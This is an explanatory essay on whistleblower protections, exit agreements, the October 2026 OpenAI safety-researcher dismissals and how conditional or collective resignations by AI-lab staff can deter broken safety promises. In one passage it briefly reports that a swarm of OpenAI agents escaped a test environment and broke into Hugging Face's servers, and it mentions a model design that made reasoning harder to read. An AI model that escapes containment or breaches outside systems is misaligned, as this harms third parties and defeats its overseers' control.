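She should first ask the card's editor about the omission, because engineers may have fixed the problem and a colleague may have repeated the test. If nobody can explain it, she has reasonable cause to believe that the card is misleading about a catastrophic risk. She is a covered employee, so SB 53 protects her if she tells her manager, uses the anonymous channel or writes to the attorney general. She should still be protected even if another team had retested the model, as long as her belief was reasonable when she reported it.

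Small changes to the facts make a large difference:

| If instead... | Her position |
|---|---|
| She works in sales | Section 1102.5 protects a report to an agency or to someone who can fix the problem |
| She is an independent contractor | Probably neither Californian law; New York's general law, if she works there |
| She works in the company's Paris office | EU rules, if she reasonably suspects a breach of the AI Act |
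| The company is listed | Securities law as well, if the result would matter to investors |
| The result concerned biased career advice | Not SB 53; perhaps section 1102.5, if she reasonably believes the omission deceived consumers |
| The omission broke no law and the danger was not catastrophic | Probably no protection in California |
| She sends the result to an outside researcher | No US whistleblower law that clearly applies |

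Even a covered employee loses most of her protection if she discloses to the wrong recipient. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, made this point about California in a post quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). He wrote that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside AI safety organisations, and that there probably shouldn't be one.

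There is a good case for his view. A company can't retrieve a secret once an employee has shared it, and private groups don't have a regulator's legal duties. But an attorney general's office may have nobody who can tell whether 6 in 50 is alarming, while an outside evaluator would know at once. As a compromise, regulators could hire such evaluators and let employees reach them through a protected channel.

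### OpenAI's exit agreements

For years, OpenAI used exit agreements to discourage former staff from speaking. Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen one, described the terms in May 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2024). The agreement forbade former employees from ever criticising the company or admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

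Vested equity is shares that an employee has already earned by working for long enough. OpenAI was therefore threatening to take back past pay, likely worth millions of dollars. This was much harsher than the fairly common practice of offering extra severance money in exchange for silence.

The secrecy clause also hid the practice from people deciding whether to join. According to AIWI, OpenAI appears to have used such terms since 2017, and more than 500 people may have signed them. The terms became public only after Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. On 11 May 2024 he confirmed in an online comment that he had given up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth to stay free to criticise the company. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

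Vox published Piper's investigation on 17 May. The next day Altman posted that OpenAI would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologised and said he hadn't known about the clawback provisions. Vox later reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on them. OpenAI then told former staff in a memo that it had never cancelled any vested units and never would. It promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also promised to release people from existing clauses, unless the clause bound both sides. Five people have said publicly that OpenAI released them from theirs.

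The memo may have been right that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares, but the threat could work without being carried out, since nearly everyone signed. A current employee in 2023 had very little reason to treat the scarcity of criticism from former colleagues as a sign that OpenAI was behaving well, because the agreement would have kept satisfied and dissatisfied people equally quiet.

In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from warning regulators. The SEC has not announced any action. Anthropic had similar terms in its standard severance agreements. It said in July 2024 that it had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones.

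These changes were voluntary, and AIWI cites Lawfare's observation that they did not change the underlying law. SB 53 has since changed part of that law by forbidding contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports. But it does not generally stop a company from asking a departing researcher to promise never to criticise it in the press. Employees can ask to see the standard exit agreement before they join, or at least well before they plan to leave.

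### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had been investigating a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently.

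The trouble seems to have begun with a press article on 1 September about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, which reportedly made the model's reasoning harder for people to read. OpenAI suspected a leak. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), summarising Wall Street Journal reporting, OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings in September, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their Signal messages. Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) reported that the company found disappearing messages turned on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research.

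#### What OpenAI says

OpenAI first said that the three employees it had fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). On 9 October it added that they had violated "clear policies" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics.

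Some evidence supports OpenAI's claim about speaking out. All three had posted publicly about AI risk for weeks, and Korbak had written on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Hundreds of OpenAI employees had also signed a petition on pacing AI development, so the company could have chosen many other people if it had wanted to punish public criticism. OpenAI also had reason to worry about security that autumn, because the police had recently arrested one of its engineers, who was accused of bugging an executive meeting room.

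#### What the researchers say

Korbak and two colleagues replied on 8 October in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. They denied being the source of the article on Astra and said it had undermined their own work. They wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also mentioned rumours about a shared board-level memo and said nobody at OpenAI had ever put that allegation to them.

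Each gave a different account of why they were dismissed. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was because of how he communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Talking to METR was my job." The letter adds that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while he was working on it.

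Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but they hadn't. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a 2026 opinion piece by Koch with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, reports that he was told OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

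#### Weighing the two accounts

Both sides could be telling the truth. A written policy might forbid sharing some technical details, while managers routinely let staff discuss them with trusted evaluators. An employee who did so would have broken a clear policy but acted within the norms. The most important missing fact is whether anyone with the authority to approve these particular conversations had done so.

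The disappearing messages don't settle this, because people use them to hide misconduct but also to stop a thief from reading old chats. If the deleted messages were innocent, the researchers have lost the best proof of it. Greenblatt was not a complete outsider to the company's safety work. Nolan reported that OpenAI had let METR and Redwood in for six days after the Hugging Face breach, though that wouldn't have authorised every later conversation with its staff. Nolan also cited a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company has good reason to protect.

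Koch and his co-writers thought OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then fired people for sharing it. This assumes the information was the kind OpenAI had promised to share, which is the point in dispute. The company may have had much stronger evidence than it has published, but so far outsiders have detailed denials from the researchers and only general accusations from OpenAI.

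On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked OpenAI what the three employees had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. Their letter also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. Constantin reported that the lawmakers wanted answers by 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

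The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI still works with METR, which is part of the company's evaluator pilot.

### How unclear rules discourage checking

Even if OpenAI has proof that all three researchers passed on secret model designs, and any reasonable company would have fired them, their colleagues can't see that proof. They know only that three people who worked closely with outside safety groups lost their jobs for breaking rules that the company has not described. A cautious employee may avoid every conversation that looks similar, including those the company permits and even wants.

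This caution is rational. Suppose an evaluator wants to ask METR whether a number in a system card looks odd. She thinks there is a 3% chance that her employer would treat the question as misconduct and fire her, which would cost her $1 million in unvested shares. Her expected loss is $30,000, and most of the benefit of asking would go to other people. A written rule that clearly allowed the question might reduce the chance of punishment to almost nothing.

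Uncertainty also affects people who never talk to outsiders. Wang's case, as she tells it, might make an employee hesitate to report that they had accidentally opened a restricted file. OpenAI may know facts that make her case very different, but colleagues who don't know them could conclude that it is safer to say nothing, which would make the company's secrets less secure.

OpenAI had good reasons not to discuss the evidence in public. Doing so might have exposed the information it was trying to protect, invaded the researchers' privacy or complicated a lawsuit. But the company can still tell its staff exactly what the rule is. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues urged OpenAI to do this by setting out how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

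A useful rule would specify which organisations staff may talk to, which subjects they may discuss, which messaging apps they may use and how long they must keep the messages. It would also name someone who can give written approval for anything else within a few days, and protect staff from punishment if they stay within that approval. This rule could be stricter than OpenAI's old norms and still make it easier to check the company's safety claims, because an evaluator with a question for METR would know whether she could ask it.

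## How conditional resignation works

The OpenAI employee who said he might have reason to quit was answering a challenge on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Many OpenAI staff had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms (Fortune, 2026), and someone asked how they could stay now that their own company had made a deal. The employee replied on 28 February 2026, the day after OpenAI signed, that he saw no reason to leave because he understood the deal to rule out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If it turned out that OpenAI was misdescribing the deal or that nobody would enforce it, he wrote, "I can see why I should quit".

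This comes close to a conditional resignation, which is a commitment to leave if a stated event happens or a stated claim proves false. The trigger is the event that obliges the person to leave. Such a commitment can stop someone from putting off a hard decision forever and give the company a reason to keep its word. A quick forum comment does neither very well, but it is a useful first draft.

### What the comment left open

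Whether OpenAI misdescribed the deal depends on which of its descriptions is checked. Goldman reported that Altman told staff the government was willing to put OpenAI's red lines in the contract, including one against using its AI to power autonomous weapons. Altman's public post that evening mentioned only "human responsibility for the use of force". A former OpenAI employee pointed out in the same online discussion that the responsible human could be very far from the decision to fire. If the contract only makes some officer answerable for what a weapon does, Altman's post was accurate but what he told staff was not. The former employee's comment doesn't settle whether that would be a reason to quit.

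Another commenter tried to write down the employee's conditions for him and found more gaps. A ban on domestic surveillance permits surveillance of foreigners. A weapon might have a human in the loop at first, but the military could later remove that person. The employee had also mentioned that OpenAI was asking the government to give other AI companies the same terms, but OpenAI could ask without any other company getting them.

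He would also be judging his employer while his pay depended on the answer, and he admitted that he probably couldn't eliminate all his own bias. Because he set no date, his statement that "so far I haven't seen any evidence" could stay true for as long as he worked there. He said he would see why one should quit, but he didn't promise to do it.

The most damaging reply was that he would never find out if OpenAI had accepted loose terms or privately agreed not to check how the Pentagon used the models. "You're never going to be told that", one person told him. Someone else called his position convenient, since he could honestly say he had seen no evidence until management volunteered some. The criticism was fair, because he would probably have seen nothing either way. He answered that he had heard other reasons why the Pentagon preferred OpenAI's deal but couldn't share them, and he hoped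 this would count as "very mild evidence". He also wanted OpenAI to publish the contract, or at least the relevant parts.

### The parts of a usable commitment

A promise can survive this reply if it has a date and says what happens when no evidence arrives. Here is how the employee might have rewritten his comment a week later:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | OpenAI's agreement forbids the Pentagon to use its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, and OpenAI may refuse service for either |
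| Evidence | Written answers from an independent lawyer who has read the signed agreement and every amendment |
| Trigger | The lawyer answers that the agreement permits either use, or that OpenAI may not refuse it |
| Judge | The lawyer; if the answers are unclear, two named colleagues who do not work on the deal |
| Date | 30 April 2026, and again 60 days after any amendment |
| Default | If nobody has provided answers by then, and management has neither asked the Pentagon for permission nor offered another independent check, I treat the trigger as met |
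| Action | I give notice within two weeks and tell management why |
| Audience | My manager and the chief strategy officer, in writing, today |

The date is hard to choose because an honest company may need time to arrange a review, but if the date is too late, the harm may already have happened. One commenter accused the employee of planning to wait until the harm had happened and then "maybe quit". The wording of a contract makes a good trigger for resigning because a lawyer can check it before anyone misuses a model.

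The table covers only half of the original comment. The other half is about whether anyone enforces the deal. That depends on what happens after deployment, which hadn't begun, so it needs a separate promise with a later date. An employee might promise to resign if, six months after the Pentagon starts using the models, no OpenAI team can read a random sample of the Pentagon's queries.

It also helps for an employee to know in advance what would persuade them to stay. When Alexander Turner tried to stop Google's Pentagon deal, he hoped that Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, would threaten to leave over it. Turner imagined the chief executive asking Dean what it would take to keep him. If Dean answered only "don't sign a bad deal", Turner thought, Google would probably sign a bad contract that looked less bad. He therefore drafted specific contract terms before the two met.

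Telling management about a promise to resign is risky, because a US employer can usually fire someone for announcing that they might leave. An employee who fears this could give a dated copy of the promise to their own lawyer instead. That would make it harder for the employee to change the terms later without noticing, but the promise couldn't influence the company while management didn't know about it.

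### How the threat is supposed to deter

If a company would profit from breaking a promise, the threat of resignations will stop it only if it expects them to cost more than it would gain. As a rough rule, the threat works if:

chance of detection × chance that staff follow through × cost to the company > gain from breaking the promise

Suppose 50 researchers have pledged to leave together if the company breaks a safety promise, and losing them would cost it $500 million in delays and recruitment. Management thinks there is a 50% chance they would leave. Breaking the promise would bring in $200 million.

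If staff have only a 10% chance of finding out, the expected cost of breaking the promise is 0.1 × 0.5 × $500 million, or $25 million. That is far below the gain, so the threat fails. A 90% chance raises the expected cost to $225 million, which exceeds the gain, so the threat succeeds. The expected cost equals the gain when the chance is 80%.

The researchers' determination to resign can't make up for a low chance of finding out that management broke its promise. Even if management were certain that all 50 would leave if they found out, a 10% chance of detection would make the expected cost only $50 million. The researchers would protect the promise much better by getting an independent lawyer to read the contract than by convincing management that they are serious.

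These numbers are invented, and few executives would make this calculation. The formula also leaves out other reasons for keeping a promise, such as lawsuits, bad press and conscience. But it shows why an unexpected resignation is a poor deterrent. Futurism reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the Pentagon deal in March. The company had already signed it by then.

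Other employees may threaten to leave if the lab keeps its promise. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* considers a lab that has promised to pause development if its models become too dangerous. The people who build its most advanced models might be angry about a pause and take valuable knowledge to competitors, which gives the lab a strong reason never to pause. In the example, keeping those people might raise what the lab gains by breaking its promise from $200 million to $600 million. The 50 researchers could not deter the lab from doing so even if the breach were certain to be detected and they were certain to resign.

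The post suggests that labs should plan for this by warning staff early, giving them other projects and offering paid time off during a pause. One reader added that labs should pay people mainly in money that keeps its value if development stops, since shares in future profits would lose much of their value. An employee who wants a company to keep a promise to pause could ask whether it has made any such plans.

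### When the evidence is secret

A serious objection to the default in the rewritten promise is that a company may have kept its word but be unable to prove it. If the Pentagon forbids any independent lawyer from reading the contract, an employee who resigns simply for lack of evidence punishes OpenAI for obeying the government.

Such a rule also removes the deterrent. In the example, if the 50 researchers will treat missing evidence as a broken promise, and the company can't lawfully provide the evidence, it faces the same expected loss of $250 million whether it keeps the promise or breaks it. Breaking the promise would therefore leave it $200 million better off than keeping it.

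More generally, the threat's strength depends on the difference between the chance that staff conclude the company broke its promise when it did and the chance that they conclude this when it didn't. If these chances are 90% and 20%, the difference is 70 percentage points, and the expected cost of breaking the promise falls from $225 million to $175 million, which is too little to deter the company. False alarms therefore weaken the threat as well as being unfair.

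This is why the default in the table makes an exception if management either offers a substitute, such as a statement from a cleared lawyer, or asks the Pentagon for permission, even if the Pentagon refuses.

A company might welcome this exception, because it would always have an excuse if the government kept refusing. An employee could respond by choosing a smaller default than resigning, such as moving to a team that does no government work until someone independent has read the contract. They may also refuse to help build something on terms that nobody they trust has seen, even if management is blameless. They are free to leave for that reason, but they shouldn't then say that the company lied.

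### Leaving together

One researcher's departure will rarely cost a company $500 million, so most employees have little leverage unless they act as a group. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) explained why groups of people who want nearly the same thing can behave very differently. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before the benefits of joining in outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

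His main example was a riot, but he also applied the model to strikes, and it works for resignations too. Imagine 100 employees whose thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 resigns alone, which leads the person with threshold 1 to resign. Their two departures lead the person with threshold 2 to resign, and so on until all 100 have left.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still resigns, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two departures. This small difference between the groups reduces the number of departures from 100 to one.

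Granovetter warned against inferring what individuals want from what the group does. An outsider who saw the single resignation would probably conclude that one employee was unhappy and 99 were satisfied. So colleagues' decisions to stay are poor evidence that they believe a safety claim. Management might also prevent further resignations by persuading one person at the right point in the sequence, without reassuring everyone.

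A group can be even more willing to leave and still do nothing. If all 100 people would leave as soon as one person did, but nobody will go first, they all stay. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) describe a group like this, waiting in frustration for somebody to start. They also found that a little randomness in individual behavior can make the outcome depend less on small gaps between thresholds. At an AI lab, for example, somebody who leaves for a better job might accidentally fill a gap if colleagues mistake the departure for a protest.

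#### A pledge that binds everyone at once

A pledge can solve the problem of going first. Members of the second group, in which only one person resigned, could be asked to sign a promise to resign that binds nobody until 50 people have signed. Exactly 50 members need no more than 49 others to leave with them, so they can all safely sign. The pledge then takes effect and they leave together. Their departure is enough for the person who was waiting for 50 resignations, then the person waiting for 51, and so on until all 100 have gone.

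*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, applies this idea across the industry. Each signer would promise to stop working on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at each leading lab also signed. The author left both numbers open. The initial list of labs was OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

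Instead of resigning, signers could take a holiday or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and refuse to do anything except safety work. They would sign with their real names, which a website would keep secret unless the pledge took effect. Until then, the website would publish only the number of signers at each lab, without naming the lab. People could withdraw if their circumstances changed, and would be expected to if they left the lab.

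The author hoped the running totals would be useful even if the pledge never took effect, since promising to give up a job is better evidence of concern than signing a statement. The author thought a low total would also be informative, because it would show that researchers are reluctant to act and so weaken the case for letting the industry regulate itself.

Requiring enough signers at every lab makes the pledge fragile. Suppose each lab needs N = 100 signers, six labs have 300 each, and the seventh has 99. Then nobody stops work, even though 1,899 people are ready to. The rule is meant to prevent a walkout at only the more cautious labs, which would help the others catch up. But it lets the least willing workforce block the walkout for everyone, and Chinese researchers may face more government scrutiny and consequences worse than losing a job. A pledge about one company's promise to its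 own staff would avoid this problem.

The website would also have to confirm that signers work where they say they do, without alerting their employers. The author knew of no risk-free way to verify a work email address. Encryption could help keep names secret until enough people had signed. Callisto, a service for people reporting sexual assault, was similarly designed to pass on reports only when enough people had named the same person. A pledge site would still have to check who its signers were.

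#### Agreeing on the trigger

Signers also have to agree on what would make them leave. In the Hacker News discussion, one person listed 19 conditions that employees might want to put on government work, ranging from a ban on all military use to letting the company publicly disclose uses it thought inappropriate. Even if most employees supported several of these, they might not agree on which one should make them resign.

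The open letter supporting Anthropic avoided the problem by not asking anyone to leave. It argued that the Pentagon's pressure on AI companies worked only if their employees didn't know where the others stood. A list of names helps employees find that out, but it doesn't reveal anyone's threshold for resigning.

Once a trigger is public, the company can also look for ways around it. A pledge to leave if OpenAI "builds autonomous weapons" would not cover selling a model to a contractor that builds them. More detailed wording closes some of these gaps and opens others, so a group probably needs a judge the signers trust to decide whether an action triggers the pledge. The judge should own no shares in the company.

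### Relying on one person

Turner thought Google would hardly notice if 100 random research engineers quit. AI teams depend on a few people who are very hard to replace, so he considered organising ten of them, then decided that Dean alone might be enough. Dean was one of Google's earliest employees and helped lead its work on the Gemini models, and Turner believed losing him would be a disaster for the company.

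He also worried that Google could easily break up a larger group. Suppose several senior people say they will leave if the company signs a contract. The chief executive could offer the most senior ones a retention bonus of, say, $15 million each, rather than try to persuade everyone. If a few accept, the others no longer know who is still committed, and each may decide that leaving alone would achieve nothing.

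Some arithmetic supports him. If a threat needs all ten members of a group to hold firm, and each has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all ten will is only about 35%. That figure is low mostly because everyone has to hold firm. If losing any five of the ten would hurt the company badly enough, the chance that enough people hold firm is over 99%. Both figures assume that people decide independently, which well-aimed bonuses would prevent.

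A single person can't be divided in this way, but the plan then depends on whether that person wants to make the threat. Turner quietly got several senior colleagues to signal that they would join Jeff Dean if he confronted the chief executive. Google signed, Dean stayed, and Turner doubts that Dean ever threatened to leave. Most employees don't have someone like Dean to persuade, so a group that can withstand losing a few members is more realistic for them.

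### Does leaving throw away influence?

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1970) wrote that people in an organisation that is going wrong can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. He thought exit had ruined voice where the most quality-conscious customers or most valuable members left. For example, when some parents move their children out of a public school, the school loses the people most likely to complain and may not be harmed enough to improve.

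The same could happen at an AI lab. The employees most likely to resign over a false safety claim are those who cared enough to check it. Once they leave, they can't compare test results with the next system card or ask awkward questions in meetings. Managers may be relieved to see them go, and the people who replace them may check less.

A conditional resignation can be seen as mainly a form of voice, because the employee makes the threat while still employed and never has to leave if it works. City Ethics, writing about local government, says an official's greatest weapon is the threat to resign in protest and reveal what the government is hiding. An in-house critic who agrees to keep everything secret gives up that threat. Lab employees have a weaker version, since confidentiality agreements still bind them after they leave, but they can usually say publicly that they resigned and which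 promise they no longer believe.

Employees can still speak out after they resign. City Ethics argues that without this "voice after exit", a resignation has little or no effect on an unethical organisation. Speaking out can also encourage those who remain. After a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, two current employees publicly confirmed some of his claims, according to Fortune (2026).

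The objection also depends on the employee having influence to lose, and Turner doubted that safety-minded staff at Google had any. Employees can test whether they have influence by trying to name a decision from the past year that went differently because they were there.

An employee who hasn't set a date in advance can use "I can do more good from inside" to justify staying after every broken promise, because there is always another decision to influence. Hirschman noted that American officials were extremely reluctant to resign in protest, even against policies they disagreed with. An employee with a written trigger at least has to compare their current reasons for staying with what they thought before the company disappointed them.

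The objection is much stronger for some people than for others. An evaluator who regularly catches errors in safety reports may do more harm than good by leaving, particularly if nobody else checks those reports. When someone who makes the models more capable leaves, it hurts the company more and safety less, unless they do the same work for a less careful competitor. A good commitment for such a person would therefore also rule out some new jobs.

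### Shares, visas and replacements

Hirschman later wrote that he had treated exit as generally costless, except where people felt loyalty, and voice as typically costly. That makes sense for a shopper changing brands, but at an AI lab the reverse is often true, because a complaint takes an afternoon and a resignation can cost millions of dollars.

Most of what an employee loses by resigning is unvested equity, the shares they will receive only if they stay. Suppose a researcher has $4 million of these shares, vesting in equal parts over the next four years. Resigning now forfeits all of it, while waiting a year saves $1 million. If the company grants more shares in the meantime, the researcher faces the same choice next year, so resigning remains expensive. With so much money at stake, the researcher should also let someone else judge whether the trigger has happened.

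A comparable job elsewhere reduces what an employee loses by resigning. In *What will OpenAI employees do now who have signed notdividedorg petition*, a user called Imustaskforhelp put the number of OpenAI signers at 98 and argued that they could easily find similar pay at another AI company. Another user was less sure that people earning a million dollars a year would act on a letter, and pointed out that when OpenAI staff threatened to leave together in 2023, they expected Microsoft to hire them and match their pay. Employees planning to leave over a broken promise can't usually count on such an offer, and a competitor that offers to match their pay may have made similar promises.

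Visas can make the threat impossible to carry out. People on an H-1B, a common US work visa for skilled foreigners, generally have 60 days after losing their job to find a new sponsor. The May 2026 proposal cites an estimate that about two thirds of top AI talent in the US was educated abroad, though many of them will since have become permanent residents or citizens. Non-profits could agree to sponsor people who resign, but they would have to offer real jobs, and few could hire dozens of expensive researchers in two months. Someone on a visa would do better to promise something they could carry out, such as asking to move to safety work.

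Granovetter made a similar point about strikes. He expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than those with it. At an AI lab, employees with permanent residence and plenty of savings can most easily go first, and if they do, others can follow more safely.

Companies can limit the damage from a resignation in advance by training a second person for every important job or hiring researchers who don't object to the work. A walkout has the same problem, because US employers may generally hire permanent replacements for people who strike over pay and conditions. Staff who stop work over a customer's conduct may have even less protection.

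AI may also make researchers easier to replace. A reader of the May 2026 proposal suggested that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on people, in which case a walkout would achieve little. The author replied that labs were generally thought to still need their researchers, but agreed that the researchers' time to have a major impact might be running out. In the earlier example, if the cost of losing the 50 researchers fell from $500 million to $250 million, the threat would fail even if staff were sure to detect a broken promise, because the expected cost of breaking it would be $125 million, less than the $200 million gain.

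### When the date passes and nobody leaves

An employee who stays after their trigger has happened makes their next threat much less believable. Suppose half of the people who make these promises are serious and would leave 90% of the time, while the other half are bluffing and would leave 10% of the time. Management initially expects a 50% chance of follow-through. If someone's trigger happens and they stay, the chance that they were serious falls to 10%, and the chance that they would carry out a second threat falls to 18%. If the chance of detection is 90% and the group's resignation would cost the company $500 million, the expected cost falls from $225 million for a group making its first threat to $81 million for a group with that record.

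Staying after threatening to resign may also make other people's threats less credible. One Hacker News commenter called anyone who signed the open letter and stayed at OpenAI a liar and a coward who was harming every future signatory. This was unfair, since the signatories had not promised in the letter to leave. But management may well have noticed how few left, and could reasonably expect the same next time.

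Turner made a better version of this argument about a 2018 pledge in which Dean, Hassabis and thousands of others promised not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Google's contract doesn't clearly commit it to helping build such weapons, so a signer could argue that staying at Google is consistent with the pledge. Turner disagreed, and thought that signers who stayed and said nothing were teaching companies to ignore the next pledge. He saw three honest options for them: explain publicly why staying is consistent with the pledge, admit that they no longer hold to it and say why, or quit.

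The same options suit someone whose condition for resigning has been met. Someone whose circumstances change after making the promise, for example because their child falls ill, can revise it honestly by telling everyone who heard the original, preferably before the condition is met. Reducing the promise to something they will keep is better than leaving a larger one that everyone expects them to break.

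No independent review of OpenAI's contract has become public. The rewritten promise would therefore have required the employee on Hacker News to give notice in May 2026, unless he had received answers privately, or management had asked the Pentagon for permission or offered another check. Under his original comment, nobody can tell whether he should have left.

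## What threats to resign have achieved

In November 2023, over 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to resign after the board dismissed the chief executive. Their threat brought him back, and it is the most successful threat to resign in the AI industry so far. Other staff protests have involved far smaller shares of the workforce and seldom included an open threat to resign, but companies changed course after some of those too.

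The table compares five disputes. The percentages are rough, and signing a letter takes much less commitment than promising to leave.

| Dispute | Who acted | Did they threaten to leave? | Could staff see the trigger? | What the company did | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 signers, or 5% of staff; about a dozen left | Some did, but not in the petition | Yes | Let the contract lapse | Bad press |
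| OpenAI, Altman's dismissal, 2023 | Over 700 signers, or 91% | Yes, in writing | Yes | Reinstated him within days | Pressure from Microsoft and investors |
| OpenAI, exit terms, 2024 | One former employee | No, he had already left | Yes, he had the document | Promised to drop the terms | A press investigation |
| OpenAI, Pentagon deal, 2026 | 98 signers of a letter backing Anthropic, by one count, or about 1%; one senior departure | Not as a group | Partly, from extracts | Announced new limits in three days | Customers, lawyers and other critics |
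| Google, classified deal, 2026 | 600 signers, later about 1,000, or under 1%; two known departures | Not publicly | Often not | Signed | Rivals had signed; fear of punishment |

### Nearly everyone at OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later, most of the staff signed a letter telling the directors that they might leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman, and would do so "imminently" unless the whole board resigned and reinstated him. Within two days OpenAI announced his return. Staff did not get everything they asked for, since Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, kept his seat.

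This threat had almost everything a conditional resignation needs. Anyone could see whether Altman was back without reading a contract or a usage log, and the deadline was only days away. Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee, so they risked little by leaving. OpenAI also had no way to replace nine-tenths of its staff.

Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, also pressed the board to bring Altman back, as did other investors. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had supported the dismissal, changed his mind and signed the letter. The board might have given in without the staff's threat, but the threat probably mattered a great deal, because Microsoft's offer to hire the staff would have meant little if they had been unwilling to go.

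The staff's letter threatening to resign did not obviously make OpenAI safer. The board belonged to a nonprofit with a duty to humanity, not to investors, and its job was to oversee management. Staff used their leverage to undo the board's most serious attempt at oversight. The directors had explained very little, so most signers were choosing a side without seeing the evidence. Employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

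The signers complained that directors had told executives that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". Even a director who was willing to see the company destroyed and cared only about safety had a reason to give in, because the walkout would have moved nearly the same people, under the same chief executive, to a company with no nonprofit board above them.

A mass threat to resign helps whoever the staff trust. In 2023, OpenAI's staff trusted Sam Altman, whose statements the board had doubted. Staff could use the same threat to enforce a safety promise or to defeat the people trying to enforce one, so an employee should ask to see each side's evidence before signing a letter that threatens resignation.

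### Google in 2018 and 2026

Google has faced staff protests over two Pentagon deals eight years apart, and gave way only the first time. In 2018 it was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, partly for targeting. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that thousands of employees signed a petition and several resigned. Press reports at the time put the numbers at about 4,000 and about a dozen. Google's leaders first defended the contract, then decided not to renew it. They also published AI principles that ruled out weapons, and later that year withdrew from bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon contract, partly because of those principles.

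In 2026, nearly 600 employees signed a letter opposing the classified deal as news of it leaked. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the number later reached about 1,000. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to do so. Alexander Turner resigned over the deal and knew of only one other person who left over it, René Mayrhofer. Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, said that management had "lost its moral compass".

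There is no public sign that either man warned Google he would leave if it signed. If neither did, their departures could not have influenced that decision, though they might influence a later one.

People who know Google told a reporter that its staff had less leverage than in 2018. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened workers' position. Companies also hoped that AI might replace some engineers. She said that Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, which made it harder to organise.

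Staff also knew less about the second deal, and those who didn't know about it couldn't threaten to leave over it. The DeepMind researcher said many colleagues were unaware of the deal because Google had never clearly told them that it was negotiating or had signed. Some had not heard of the protest letter either. Google did circulate a memo about responsible AI and military partnerships, but did not acknowledge the agreement in it.

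Refusing had also become riskier. In 2018 Google mainly risked losing military work. By April 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing similar terms and told defence contractors to stop using its products. An executive who feared the same punishment might have signed even if as many people had protested as in 2018.

The Pentagon also had other suppliers. By early May, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, according to Nolan, so a refusal by Google would not have deprived the military of AI. This probably made it easier for Google's leaders to justify signing. But it can't explain the whole difference, because the Pentagon had alternatives in 2018 too. After the first protest led Google to leave Maven, the project continued, and Palantir took over work on it.

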